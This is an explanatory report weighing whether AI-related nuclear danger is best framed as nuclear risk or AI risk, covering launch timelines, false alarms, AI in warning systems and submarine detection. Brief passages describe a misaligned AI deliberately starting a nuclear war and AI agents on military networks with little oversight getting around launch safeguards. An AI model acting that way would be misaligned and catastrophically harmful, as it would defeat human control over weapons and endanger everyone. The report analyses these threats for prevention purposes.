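# Nuclear risk or AI risk: which framing better serves the prevention of nuclear war

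## How a nuclear war could start, and where AI comes in

A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. No state has used one in combat since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Efforts to prevent their use are about as old as the weapons and have their own treaties, institutions and vocabulary. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered the field late, and specialists disagree on whether it adds another nuclear risk or a different kind of problem that needs its own measures. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a state might come to use a nuclear weapon and how little time the people in charge may have.

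### Arsenals, deterrence and command

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use. States had deployed some 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. North Korea may have assembled about 60. All these figures are estimates, and the expiry of the New START treaty in February 2026 ended the official declarations that had supported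 the American and Russian ones. A tally by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists gives the same totals but 3,912 deployed warheads. The two counts share authors, so the matching figures do not independently confirm each other.

Governments justify these weapons mainly by deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than it could gain. The threat depends on weapons that would survive an attack. If a state keeps all its missiles in known places and a rival can destroy them in a single attack, the rival has a reason to strike first, and the weaker state, seeing this, has a reason to launch before it is hit. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes the temptation on both sides. Ballistic missile submarines provide much of it because they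 are hard to find. Missiles in silos are in fixed locations, which makes them natural targets for counterforce, meaning attacks aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons and their command systems. Kristensen and Korda point out that leaders who have put many of their best warheads in silos may therefore feel pressed to launch early in a crisis.

Retaliation also requires somebody to learn of the attack and get an order out. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the American version, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise it from 2025 through 2034. Its designers have to ensure that the weapons always work on a valid order and never work without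 one, and these two demands conflict. In the United States, only the president can give an order to use nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree.

### Four routes to nuclear use

In this report, a pathway is any chain of events that ends in the use of a nuclear weapon. Pathways fall into four broad types, though a real case could easily combine them.

The simplest way a nuclear war could start is a deliberate attack. A leader who understands the facts decides to strike, perhaps to gain an advantage or out of fear that waiting would mean being disarmed. American law does not limit the president to retaliation. Still, the former officials interviewed about US launch authority in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) thought an unprompted launch order was very unlikely. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle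 that an order would more likely come during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear adversary, or during a regional conflict that had grown beyond what anyone expected.

A nuclear war could start through escalation from a conventional war. Specialists call this escalation inadvertent when neither side set out to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that during the fighting of May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, although both governments took steps to contain the conflict. Such an attack can look to the country being hit like an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, even if it is not meant as one.

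In the false-alarm route, a leader orders "retaliation" for an attack that is not happening. Warning systems have produced false alerts on several occasions, most of them during the Cold War. The fourth route is unauthorized or accidental launch, in which a weapon goes off without a valid order. Engineering safeguards are strongest against this route. Knight-Boyle judges that locks on the weapons, authentication codes and keys that several people must turn together make such a launch extremely unlikely in the United States. But those safeguards do not stop a valid order based on false information.

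### From warning to decision

The danger of a false alarm comes mostly from time pressure. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out the American timetable, given below, for responding to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer, and the National Security Archive (2019) calls him the most persistent critic of rapid launch.

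About a minute after a Russian launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and pass the data to warning teams in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. By minute 4, the teams must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, go through the response options with their expected casualties, and recommend one. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. The president deliberates until about minute 17. If the president decides to launch, the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends the order to the crews by minute 20. US missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and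 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

This leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate, in line with the "less than 10 minutes" that analysts usually give. This margin is called decision time, the minutes a leader has between a warning of attack and the last moment to respond before impact. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time a Russian land-based missile takes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). On Blair's figures, nearly ten minutes pass between the president's order and the launch of the last silo missile, so with a fifteen-minute flight the president would have to give the order at around minute five, and may not yet be on the line by then.

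Satellites and radars are both used because of a principle called dual phenomenology, under which an assessment of attack draws on two independent sources of information that work by different physical principles. A reflection or fault that triggers a heat sensor does not tend to produce a radar echo as well. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false signal during some period. If the errors were unrelated, the chance of both showing the same false attack would be one in a million. But a software fault or a hacked network that affected both streams of data would bring the odds back towards one in a thousand. The radar data also arrives when the president is already deliberating, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president under such pressure might order a launch before receiving it.

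The deadline comes from an option called launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean roughly the same thing. Submarines at sea do not need this option. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing at around minute 35, after the first warheads have hit, and lose nothing by waiting. The hurry arises because an attack could destroy the missiles in silos and cut off the command system. Missiles cannot be called back after launch.

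Defenders and critics disagree about how far this option binds a president. Its defenders, whose case the Council on Foreign Relations summarises, say that nothing obliges the president to use it, that enough American forces would survive a first strike, and that the Biden administration said as much in 2022. Critics focus on how the decision would be made in practice. Blair (2007) described the procedure in both Moscow and Washington as going to war by checklist, with much of the decision quasi-automatic. The two positions are compatible, since a president may be free to wait and still face a set of prepared options, a recommendation and a countdown. In a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues distinguished the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning from the worry that, with little time to decide, it might respond to a real nuclear attack in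 haste and miscalculate. Kristensen and Korda report that China is also building an early-warning system and moving towards a similar missile posture.

### Where AI could enter

AI could affect the false-alarm route through the sensors and the analysis of their data. Software that separates missile plumes from other sources of heat, or merges hundreds of data feeds into one picture, might detect an attack sooner and rule out a false one faster. In ChinaTalk's podcast conversation *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, argued that this might give a president a few more minutes, and that those minutes matter a great deal. The same software could also defeat the purpose of having two kinds of sensor. If one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, an error in the model can appear in both, so two agreeing reports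 are little stronger evidence than one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects crisis conditions to strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence.

AI could also influence the advice leaders receive, which matters for every route to nuclear war that involves a leader's decision. Vaddi can imagine a model that recommends strike options or marks targets as already destroyed. Shanahan worries more about a less visible use of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer, advise or act through language. An analyst might use an LLM for routine work, the result might pass into a broader assessment, and that assessment might reach a nuclear briefing with no label showing that part of it came from an LLM.

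In a conventional war, AI can speed up targeting and make weapons more autonomous, which leaves commanders less time to notice that a strike has affected nuclear assets. Faked audio or video of a political leader could mislead the other side about what is coming. A cyber intrusion into a warning network could cause a false alarm or look like the start of an attack. Older NC3 equipment was largely safe from hackers because it was not connected to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to erode that protection. Skilled intruders, or AI agents acting on military networks with little oversight, might also find a way around the safeguards against unauthorized launch, though this would be much harder than corrupting a warning.

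AI could make a deliberate attack more likely by changing the balance of forces. If it helped a state reliably find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, the rival could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to strike first. Rivalry over AI could also increase the risk, because a government that expected a competitor's lead in AI to become decisive might be tempted to act while it still had the means, whether or not anyone had connected AI to a nuclear weapon. This is the most speculative possibility, because it depends on what governments come to believe about technology that does not yet exist.

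Almost none of these cases involve a machine that launches missiles, so it is important to distinguish AI that decides from AI that informs. AI that decides would select or trigger the use of a nuclear weapon. The United States ruled this out in its 2022 nuclear policy, which requires a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must make the decision. AI that informs shapes what that person believes when making it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control who spoke alongside Vaddi, rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) because of this distinction. He wants AI used in early warning and detection, with the choice to use nuclear weapons left to the president. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is now used mainly in support functions such as maintenance and training.

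The line between human and machine decisions is less firm than it looks. A president who has seven minutes to respond and is told that software has confirmed an attack still formally decides, but has almost nothing to go on except the software's output. Vaddi raised a case that arises after the president's decision, in which the president approves a strike plan and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without separate approval for each target.

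### Two framings of the danger

In the nuclear-risk framing, any contribution from AI is one cause of nuclear war among many, and the main response is to lower nuclear risk whatever its cause. In the AI-risk framing, AI is the source of the danger, and the main response is to address how AI is built and used and the race to develop it. People who hold either view can accept all the facts above.

The two framings suggest different remedies if an AI-assisted warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Under the nuclear-risk framing, the natural response is to remove the need to act within minutes, for instance by giving up launch under attack. That would make this false alarm less dangerous, along with one caused by a faulty chip or a tired operator. Under the AI-risk framing, the response would be to test the model on unfamiliar inputs, keep it away from one of the two sensor streams,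 or bar it from warning altogether. A government could do both, but the two responses would compete for money and summit time.

So the practical choice is where to put money, expertise and diplomatic effort. A budget for modernising NC3 can pay for tougher satellites or for people who test AI models. A delegation that can get one item onto a leaders' agenda has to choose between a pledge about AI and, say, limits on missiles. Expertise may be the scarcest of the three. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he and many of his colleagues cannot keep up with McGuire on what AI can and cannot do in their own area of work. He also recalled that when AI first came up, nuclear officials asked why they should add it to a list of concerns that already included China, Russia and delayed weapons programmes. When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, people at the Defense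 Department found the idea weird. He says everyone now thinks about the risk daily.

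## Is AI-related nuclear danger simply part of nuclear risk?

The simplest case for the nuclear-risk framing is an argument from classification. A nuclear war that AI helped to cause would still be a nuclear war, so people who work to prevent nuclear war are already working to prevent that one. Step by step, this subset argument runs as follows:

1. Every nuclear war that AI helps to cause is a nuclear war.
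2. The chance of a nuclear war with AI among its causes is therefore part of the total chance of nuclear war.
3. Work that lowers nuclear risk lowers the chance of nuclear war, whatever its cause.
4. So work that lowers nuclear risk already covers the danger from AI, which needs no programme of its own.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition. Step 3 is flawed because a measure can lower total nuclear risk without lowering every part of it. Safeguards against unauthorized launch, for example, lower the total but do nothing about a false warning from a faulty AI model. General work on nuclear risk reduces the AI-related part only where it acts on a pathway that AI also affects, and someone has to check whether it does.

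The same argument would also make specialists in nuclear arms control unnecessary. Every nuclear war is a war, so work to prevent wars between great powers covers nuclear war in the same sense, and general diplomacy would be enough. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, for practical reasons. A hotline between two governments may improve safety more for the money than another round of talks on a territorial dispute, and the people who can install a hotline usually cannot settle the dispute.

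To decide whether AI deserves separate attention, a government would need to know how much of nuclear risk comes from AI, which measures have the most effect for a given effort, and who can carry them out. Classifying the danger as nuclear risk or AI risk does not help answer any of these questions.

### An exchange about where AI belongs

Readers argued over this question in the comments on *Nuclear weapons*, a problem profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit. The profile is a typical example of the nuclear-risk framing. It lists AI in nuclear command and control as one possible source of new risk, alongside space-based missile defences, and describes it as uncertain whether either technology would do harm on balance.

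The first commenter was apparently Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). He found it a little striking that AI got so little space, given that the same organisation elsewhere takes seriously the prospect of transformative AI within a few decades. He thought faster AI progress could raise the risk of nuclear war. His weak guess was that AI-linked risks might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so, though he admitted he had no great basis for putting numbers on it.

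Matt Boyd, a New Zealand-based writer on catastrophic risk, agreed that AI and nuclear weapons interact, including in ways that do not require human-level AI. He also thought that many, perhaps most, of the ways AI could lead to human extinction would do so through another disaster, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war, a war between great powers or a collapse of food production. He therefore wanted more effort spent on those disasters, in case the attempt to "solve" AI fails.

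A third commenter went further, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, essentially all of its dangers come about through something more concrete. The commenter therefore found it confusing to rank "AI risk" against "nuclear risk", since the two categories differ in generality. Broader categories also include more danger. LLMs are less dangerous than AI as a whole, AI is less dangerous than computers in general, and computers are less dangerous than subatomic particles, which make up everything, but nobody would conclude that philanthropists should fund work on subatomic particles. The commenter advised comparing the cost-effectiveness of specific kinds of intervention, as charity evaluators such as GiveWell do.

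This weakens both framings. The claim that AI accounts for most of the danger doesn't justify favouring AI measures unless good ones exist, and the claim that AI is only a part of nuclear risk doesn't justify favouring general measures. But the size of a risk still limits how much measures aimed at it can achieve, which the comment doesn't mention. If AI contributed 2% of nuclear risk, no measure aimed purely at AI could reduce nuclear risk by more than 2%, however cheap or clever it was.

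Vagueness is another reason to be careful with estimates attached to broad labels. The forum user bgarfinkel has observed that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. A vague danger is difficult to rule out, so a high initial estimate can persist for a long time. AI risk is much harder to analyse than the risk from nuclear weapons, which may explain part of the gap between people's estimates of the two.

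### What a share of the risk means

AI's attributable share of nuclear risk is the fraction that would vanish if AI contributed nothing and all else stayed the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war in a given decade would be 5% without AI, and that AI multiplies it by 1.6, to 8%. AI then accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points, so its attributable share is 37.5%. In general, if AI multiplies the risk by *m*, its share is (*m* − 1)/*m*.

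Suppose two measures cost the same. The first is general, such as giving every leader more decision time, and cuts the underlying 5% risk by a fifth, to 4%. AI still multiplies that by 1.6, so the total falls from 8% to 6.4%, a reduction of 1.6 points. The second deals only with AI. It halves what AI adds to the multiplier, from 0.6 to 0.3, so the total falls to 5% times 1.3, or 6.5%, a reduction of 1.5 points.

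The general measure does slightly better. Of the 1.6 points of risk it removes, 0.6 come from reducing AI's contribution, although nobody designed it with AI in mind. The subset argument is right in this respect, because when AI makes existing dangers worse, reducing those dangers also reduces what AI can add to them.

But which measure reduces risk more depends on the numbers. The general measure removes a fifth of the total risk, however large AI's share is. The AI measure removes half of AI's share, so it removes more once that share passes 40%, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.67. If AI accounted for most of nuclear risk, as the first commenter guessed, the multiplier would be above 2. At exactly 2, the total risk would be 10%, and the AI measure would remove 2.5 points while the general one would remove 2. Cost can matter just as much. With the original multiplier of 1.6,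 an AI measure at half the price would remove 3 points per unit of money, compared with 1.6 for the general measure.

In the example so far, AI multiplies dangers that would exist without it. If AI instead adds 3 percentage points through a separate pathway, the total is still 8% and AI's share is still 37.5%, but the general measure no longer reduces AI's 3 points.

| Chance of nuclear war per decade (invented numbers) | AI multiplies the existing risk | AI adds a separate pathway |
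|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| General measure only | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| AI measure only | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Both measures | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Underlying risk gone, AI unchanged | 0.0% | 3.0% |

With a separate pathway, the general measure saves only 1 point, while the AI measure still saves 1.5. So the choice between them can depend on how AI causes harm, even when everyone agrees on the amount.

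AI probably both multiplies existing nuclear risks and creates separate pathways to nuclear war. A false alarm from an AI-assisted warning system is mostly an existing risk multiplied, since longer decision time would help with it as with any other false alarm. An attack by a government that fears a rival's coming lead in AI is closer to a separate pathway, since better radars and longer decision time would not remove the motive. Some general measures would still help, such as submarines that could retaliate after any attack, because they make a rival a poor target whatever the attacker's reasons.

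If AI only multiplies an existing risk, removing that risk removes everything, so the bottom row of the table gives the underlying causes an attributable share of 100%. AI's share is 37.5%, which brings the total to 137.5%. This is not an error, because the shares of causes that interact can add up to more than 100%. If a barn burns down because of a spark and dry hay, removing either would have saved it, so each is responsible for the whole fire. A government therefore cannot divide its budget in proportion to these shares, and AI's 37.5% does not leave 62.5% for everything else. Reductions in risk do not simply add up either. In the multiplying column, the two measures together reduce the risk by 2.8 points rather than 3.1, because they remove some of the same risk.

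A war that involves AI is also easy to confuse with a war that AI causes. If AI one day processes the data in every early-warning system, every false alarm will be "AI-linked". But AI's attributable share of those alarms is zero if the older software would have raised them too, and negative if AI catches errors that the older software would have missed. The first commenter's guess about AI-linked risks could therefore be true even if the attributable share were small.

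Cotton-Barratt's essay considers whether AI might make nuclear war less likely. As a deliberately crude starting point, Cotton-Barratt supposes that rapid AI progress is as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so if the starting risk is low, the expected risk would be about five times as high. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but the asymmetry does not depend on it, because a small risk can rise by much more than it can fall. The higher-risk outcome therefore dominates the average even for someone who has no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk.

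### When an AI catastrophe would be a nuclear one

People whose main concern is AI instead see nuclear war as one of the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, and if the two commenters are right, it is one of rather few. One commenter's claim that all of AI's dangers must act through something concrete is close to a truism, because software needs some physical means to kill anyone. Boyd's claim that most routes to extinction involve disasters already on the list, such as pandemics and nuclear war, is substantive and could be wrong.

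*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter, offers him some support, though only on military uses of AI. It concludes that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, given what they cost and how many of them states make or are likely to make. It finds a significantly higher potential for catastrophe where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons. This is plausible, because nuclear arsenals already exist, while no existing drone fleet has comparable destructive power.

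In a more extreme case, a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could start a nuclear war on purpose. Cotton-Barratt sets this case aside in a footnote because misaligned AI already gets a lot of attention and the mechanisms are quite different. The case matters for the subset argument because only some general nuclear measures would help. Measures that work through the judgment of political and military leaders, such as hotlines and crisis training, would do very little, since the leaders would not be the ones choosing war. Smaller arsenals, or weapons that take a long time to make ready, would still limit what anyone could do with the weapons.

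Closing off the nuclear route might not stop such a system, which could use a pathogen or attack infrastructure instead. Anyone trying to prevent AI catastrophes therefore has to discount the value of nuclear measures to allow for this substitution. The discount doesn't apply when the aim is to prevent nuclear war, because the measures still achieve that aim if the system switches to another method. People who disagree about the two framings may simply have different aims.

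*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post, models possible futures up to 2100. It attributes nearly half the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity to AI-related causes, and most of the rest to nuclear war and biological risks. A division like this needs a rule for classifying nuclear wars provoked by an AI race, or it may count those wars twice. Classifying them under AI instead of nuclear war raises AI's share and lowers the nuclear share, but leaves the total danger unchanged. AI's share is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI measure would do to prevent nuclear war.

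A nuclear war could also affect how AI is developed. Cotton-Barratt expects that it would leave most technology intact but make the surviving powers more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for doing it carefully. In the debate over the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one contributor argues more broadly that nuclear weapons pose an existential risk (a risk of ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects) mostly through indirect effects. Asking only whether today's arsenals could kill everyone would therefore miss most of the risk. On this view, a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation, damage liberal democracy or lead to the release of biological weapons.

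The size of this indirect effect is still guesswork. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the indirect existential risk from nuclear war at around ten times the direct risk, and the third commenter called adjustments of this sort very arbitrary. Multiplying the direct risk is probably the wrong way to estimate the indirect risk, because the damage a war would do to cooperation between states has no obvious connection with the odds that a nuclear winter would kill everyone. For example, a comment on *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review* puts the direct chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year, and infers that even a tenfold indirect effect should hardly change how pressing the problem is. But someone could accept that direct figure and still think the indirect risk is large.

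### The case for starting with AI

The best argument for the AI-risk framing is that AI could be a common cause of several catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt describes an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific research and governments face much faster advances in technology, including military technology, than they are used to. He sees three large dangers in such a period: misaligned AI, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and nuclear war. He is unsure which is the biggest. If these dangers share a cause, a measure that acts on it could reduce all three, while a limit on missiles reduces only the danger of nuclear war.

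Suppose the AI measure in the toy example removed not only 1.5 points of nuclear risk but also half a point of risk from an engineered pandemic as bad as a nuclear war. Its total would be 2 points, more than the general measure's 1.6. A head of government would count the extra half point, but an official with a budget for nuclear security has no mandate to. The AI-risk framing is therefore more persuasive at the top of a government than inside a defence ministry. For the narrower purpose of preventing nuclear war, benefits elsewhere matter only as a tie-breaker.

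The other part of the case is about who can act. Nuclear policy is directed at the nine states with nuclear weapons, mainly at their military commands and foreign ministries. It does not govern the companies that train AI models or the agencies that regulate them. Cotton-Barratt describes a commitment problem in which a state that is falling behind in AI sees war as its last chance, and its rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is ahead. Nuclear policy also has no ready instrument for this problem, because a treaty on warheads does not provide that promise.

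It is unclear how best to reduce AI-related nuclear danger. Cotton-Barratt proposes early agreements on sharing the power that AI brings as well as the material benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. He also wants decision-makers to have better analysis of the strategic situation, and wants AI to be discussed as a challenge for humanity rather than a contest between nations. AI might help with arms inspections or negotiations, though he expects the dangers to arrive before anyone trusts the tools enough. He thinks a lasting slowdown of AI progress would reduce the risk, but he finds it hard to identify actions that would cause one. A temporary pause could backfire if some states continued in secret or if progress afterwards came in a rush.

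These proposals come from an essay, and no government has tried them. A reader, Juan Garcia, doubted that the informational ones would achieve much. He cited a comparison of pandemic measures in which trying to change people's knowledge and beliefs had negligible effects, while providing social support and removing practical obstacles worked better. Cotton-Barratt answered that pandemic measures have to move a whole population, whereas preventing nuclear war requires moving a few decision-makers, who may be more open to argument. The distinction is reasonable but rests on his impression of how leaders behave.

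Labels also affect who works on what. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a critique of the effective altruism movement's thinking about such dangers, notes that a conference networking app had two categories for AI and one for nuclear security, but none for systemic risk. Someone working on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons had to choose one. The app is a minor example, but ministries and foundations draw up their programmes in a similar way, and a problem that is formally part of everyone's portfolio may end up with nobody working on it. A separate AI programme could be worth having for that reason alone, even if it classified every case as nuclear risk.

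### Measures that work when the diagnosis is wrong

Defenders of the nuclear-risk framing can reasonably reply that general measures work even when a government has misjudged the cause. In the 80k After Hours podcast episode *Why we're entering a new nuclear age*, the researcher Christian Ruhl uses seatbelts and airbags as an analogy for measures that limit a nuclear war once it has begun, including civil defence and ways of managing escalation during the fighting. A seatbelt protects a passenger whether the driver was drunk or the brakes failed. The analogy suits measures that act shortly before nuclear use even better, because they prevent the war instead of limiting it.

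AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) expresses strong concern about AI but still largely treats the danger as part of nuclear risk. The article argues that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, and that bans on AI control of nuclear launches are largely symbolic. Its main proposal for arms control is to regulate hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and can reduce a leader's decision time to less than ten minutes. Limiting these missiles would preserve decision time regardless of what software steers them, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can assess an AI model. But the article also calls for educating leaders about what AI can and cannot do, which fits the AI-risk framing.

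For a government that cares only about the expected risk, this robustness adds nothing to the case for the general measure, because the average savings already reflect it. Suppose the government thinks AI is equally likely to have no effect on nuclear risk or to multiply it by 2.2, which gives the same average multiplier as before, 1.6. The general measure saves 1 point in the first case and 2.2 in the second, an average of 1.6. The AI measure saves nothing in the first case and 3 points in the second, an average of 1.5. Both averages match the original example. Robustness matters to a government that wants to be sure of achieving something, or that suspects its estimate of AI's effect is too high.

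The reply has two other weak points. A general measure is robust only across the pathways it affects, and it did noticeably worse in the table's column where AI adds a pathway of its own. General measures can also be hard to get adopted. Launch under attack has survived decades of criticism from people who once served in the system, including Bruce Blair. If a government will not give it up for the sake of general safety, a modest rule about AI in warning systems may be the only improvement available, even if the general measure would have helped slightly more.

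Funders who agree on AI's share of nuclear risk might still spend differently, because each has to consider what its next dollar would achieve. 80,000 Hours estimates spending on nuclear risk at around $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, and philanthropic spending at only around $30 million. A foundation might therefore find cheap opportunities that a defence ministry has overlooked. In *Nearterm extinction risk from AI is wildly closer to total AI x-risk*, a forum comment, the writer reports having favoured giving nuclear work unrelated to AI less than 1% of what would go to AI at the margin, on the grounds that AI's near-term risks were larger, more neglected and easier to reduce. That judgment covers risks to humanity's survival from AI of every kind, so someone trying to prevent nuclear war could accept it and still spend most of a budget on missiles and warning systems.

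The uncertain government in the example could also find out more before it chooses. If it learned that AI had no effect, it would take the general measure and save 1 point. If it learned that AI multiplied the risk by 2.2, it would take the AI measure and save 3. That averages 2 points, compared with 1.6 for the best choice without that knowledge. On these invented numbers, knowing how AI affects nuclear risk is worth 0.4 points, four times the difference between the two measures.

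## How AI could weaken deterrence without controlling a launch

Even if people make every launch decision, AI could make a state less confident that it could retaliate after an attack, or lead it to believe that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead. Ordinary nuclear measures would work well against some of these dangers and badly against others.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its weapons at about the same time, including missiles kept hidden on submarines or, in Russia and China, on trucks so that they survive an attack. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might find these submarines and trucks.

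A submarine leaves faint traces: noise, a distortion of the local magnetic field from its steel hull, and perhaps a surface wake detectable by radar satellites. None of these is reliable alone, but software that combined them with readings from thousands of sensors and underwater drones might recognise a pattern that a human analyst would miss. On land, American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and a model trained on pictures of mobile launchers could search it far faster. In unclassified studies of an attack on these launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing down its location would also reduce the number of warheads needed.

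Even a very good search may not be enough, because it has to succeed against every target. Suppose a state has ten launchers, each hidden independently of the others, and an attacker has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each one. The chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰. If *p* is 0.5, that is about 0.1%. If *p* is 0.9, it is about 35%, so an attacker that expects to destroy nine of the ten launchers still has about a 65% chance of facing retaliation. For a 90% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a *p* of about 0.99. A single surviving launcher could do catastrophic damage, since one missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

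This calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a breakthrough in detection could make that assumption false. Suppose each launcher still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, but only because the attacker has a new technique that has a 90% chance of exposing all the launchers and otherwise exposes none. The chance that no launcher survives is then 90%, however many are built.

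| Each launcher's chance of destruction | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, each found separately | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9, each found separately | 35% | 12% |
| 0.9, through one technique that exposes all or none | 90% | 90% |

Hiding weapons in different ways protects them better against a breakthrough in detection. Suppose a country has ten launchers, and without a breakthrough an attacker has a separate 50% chance of destroying each one. If a single breakthrough, with a 10% chance of happening, would let the attacker find and destroy all ten, the chance that none survives is about 10%. If five are at sea and five on land, and each group could be exposed only by its own unrelated breakthrough, also with a 10% chance, the chance that none survives falls to about 1.6%. The worry specific to AI is that one advance in data analysis might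 expose both groups.

Fear of such an advance can do harm before anyone achieves it. In the 35% case, the likely retaliation should deter almost any attacker. But the defender faces a one-in-three chance of losing its whole force, and cannot know the attacker's true odds. It may decide to launch on earlier and weaker evidence, which makes every false alarm more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes nuclear powers "inching towards hair-trigger alert" for this reason, and accepts that the mere impression of a rival's new capability might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also warns that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

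An attacker would also have doubts, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

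### Will the oceans become transparent?

Specialists disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. Asia Times reports a forecast by David Stupples that AI and networked sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. The idea predates the current generation of AI. Evading detection might prove impossible, according to a report introduced in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020).

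The two former officials on ChinaTalk disagreed too. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks nobody can count on hiding a vessel hundreds of feet long, even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class missile submarine, a programme estimated to cost about $128 billion in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* (Cote, 2019). Vaddi doesn't think transparent oceans are close, but he can imagine even a 10% increase in risk changing how the United States deploys its forces.

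The most recent detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), supports Vaddi's view. It examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, really improves detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable now.

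That last condition matters because some fleets are easier to find than others. Stefanick (2025) points out that Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier for American attack submarines to detect and leave from ports near US allies. Russia and China therefore keep them near home and try to make those waters dangerous for anyone hunting them. Even so, according to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory weapons for at least 20 years.

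Much of the scepticism about using AI to find submarines comes from physics. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. AI can separate a faint signal from noise, but only if that signal reaches a sensor. A searcher would need vast numbers of sensors, many in waters where the other side could jam or destroy them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats AI-guided drones that trail submarines as a serious prospect, but describes real-time data transmission from deep water as a distant aspiration.

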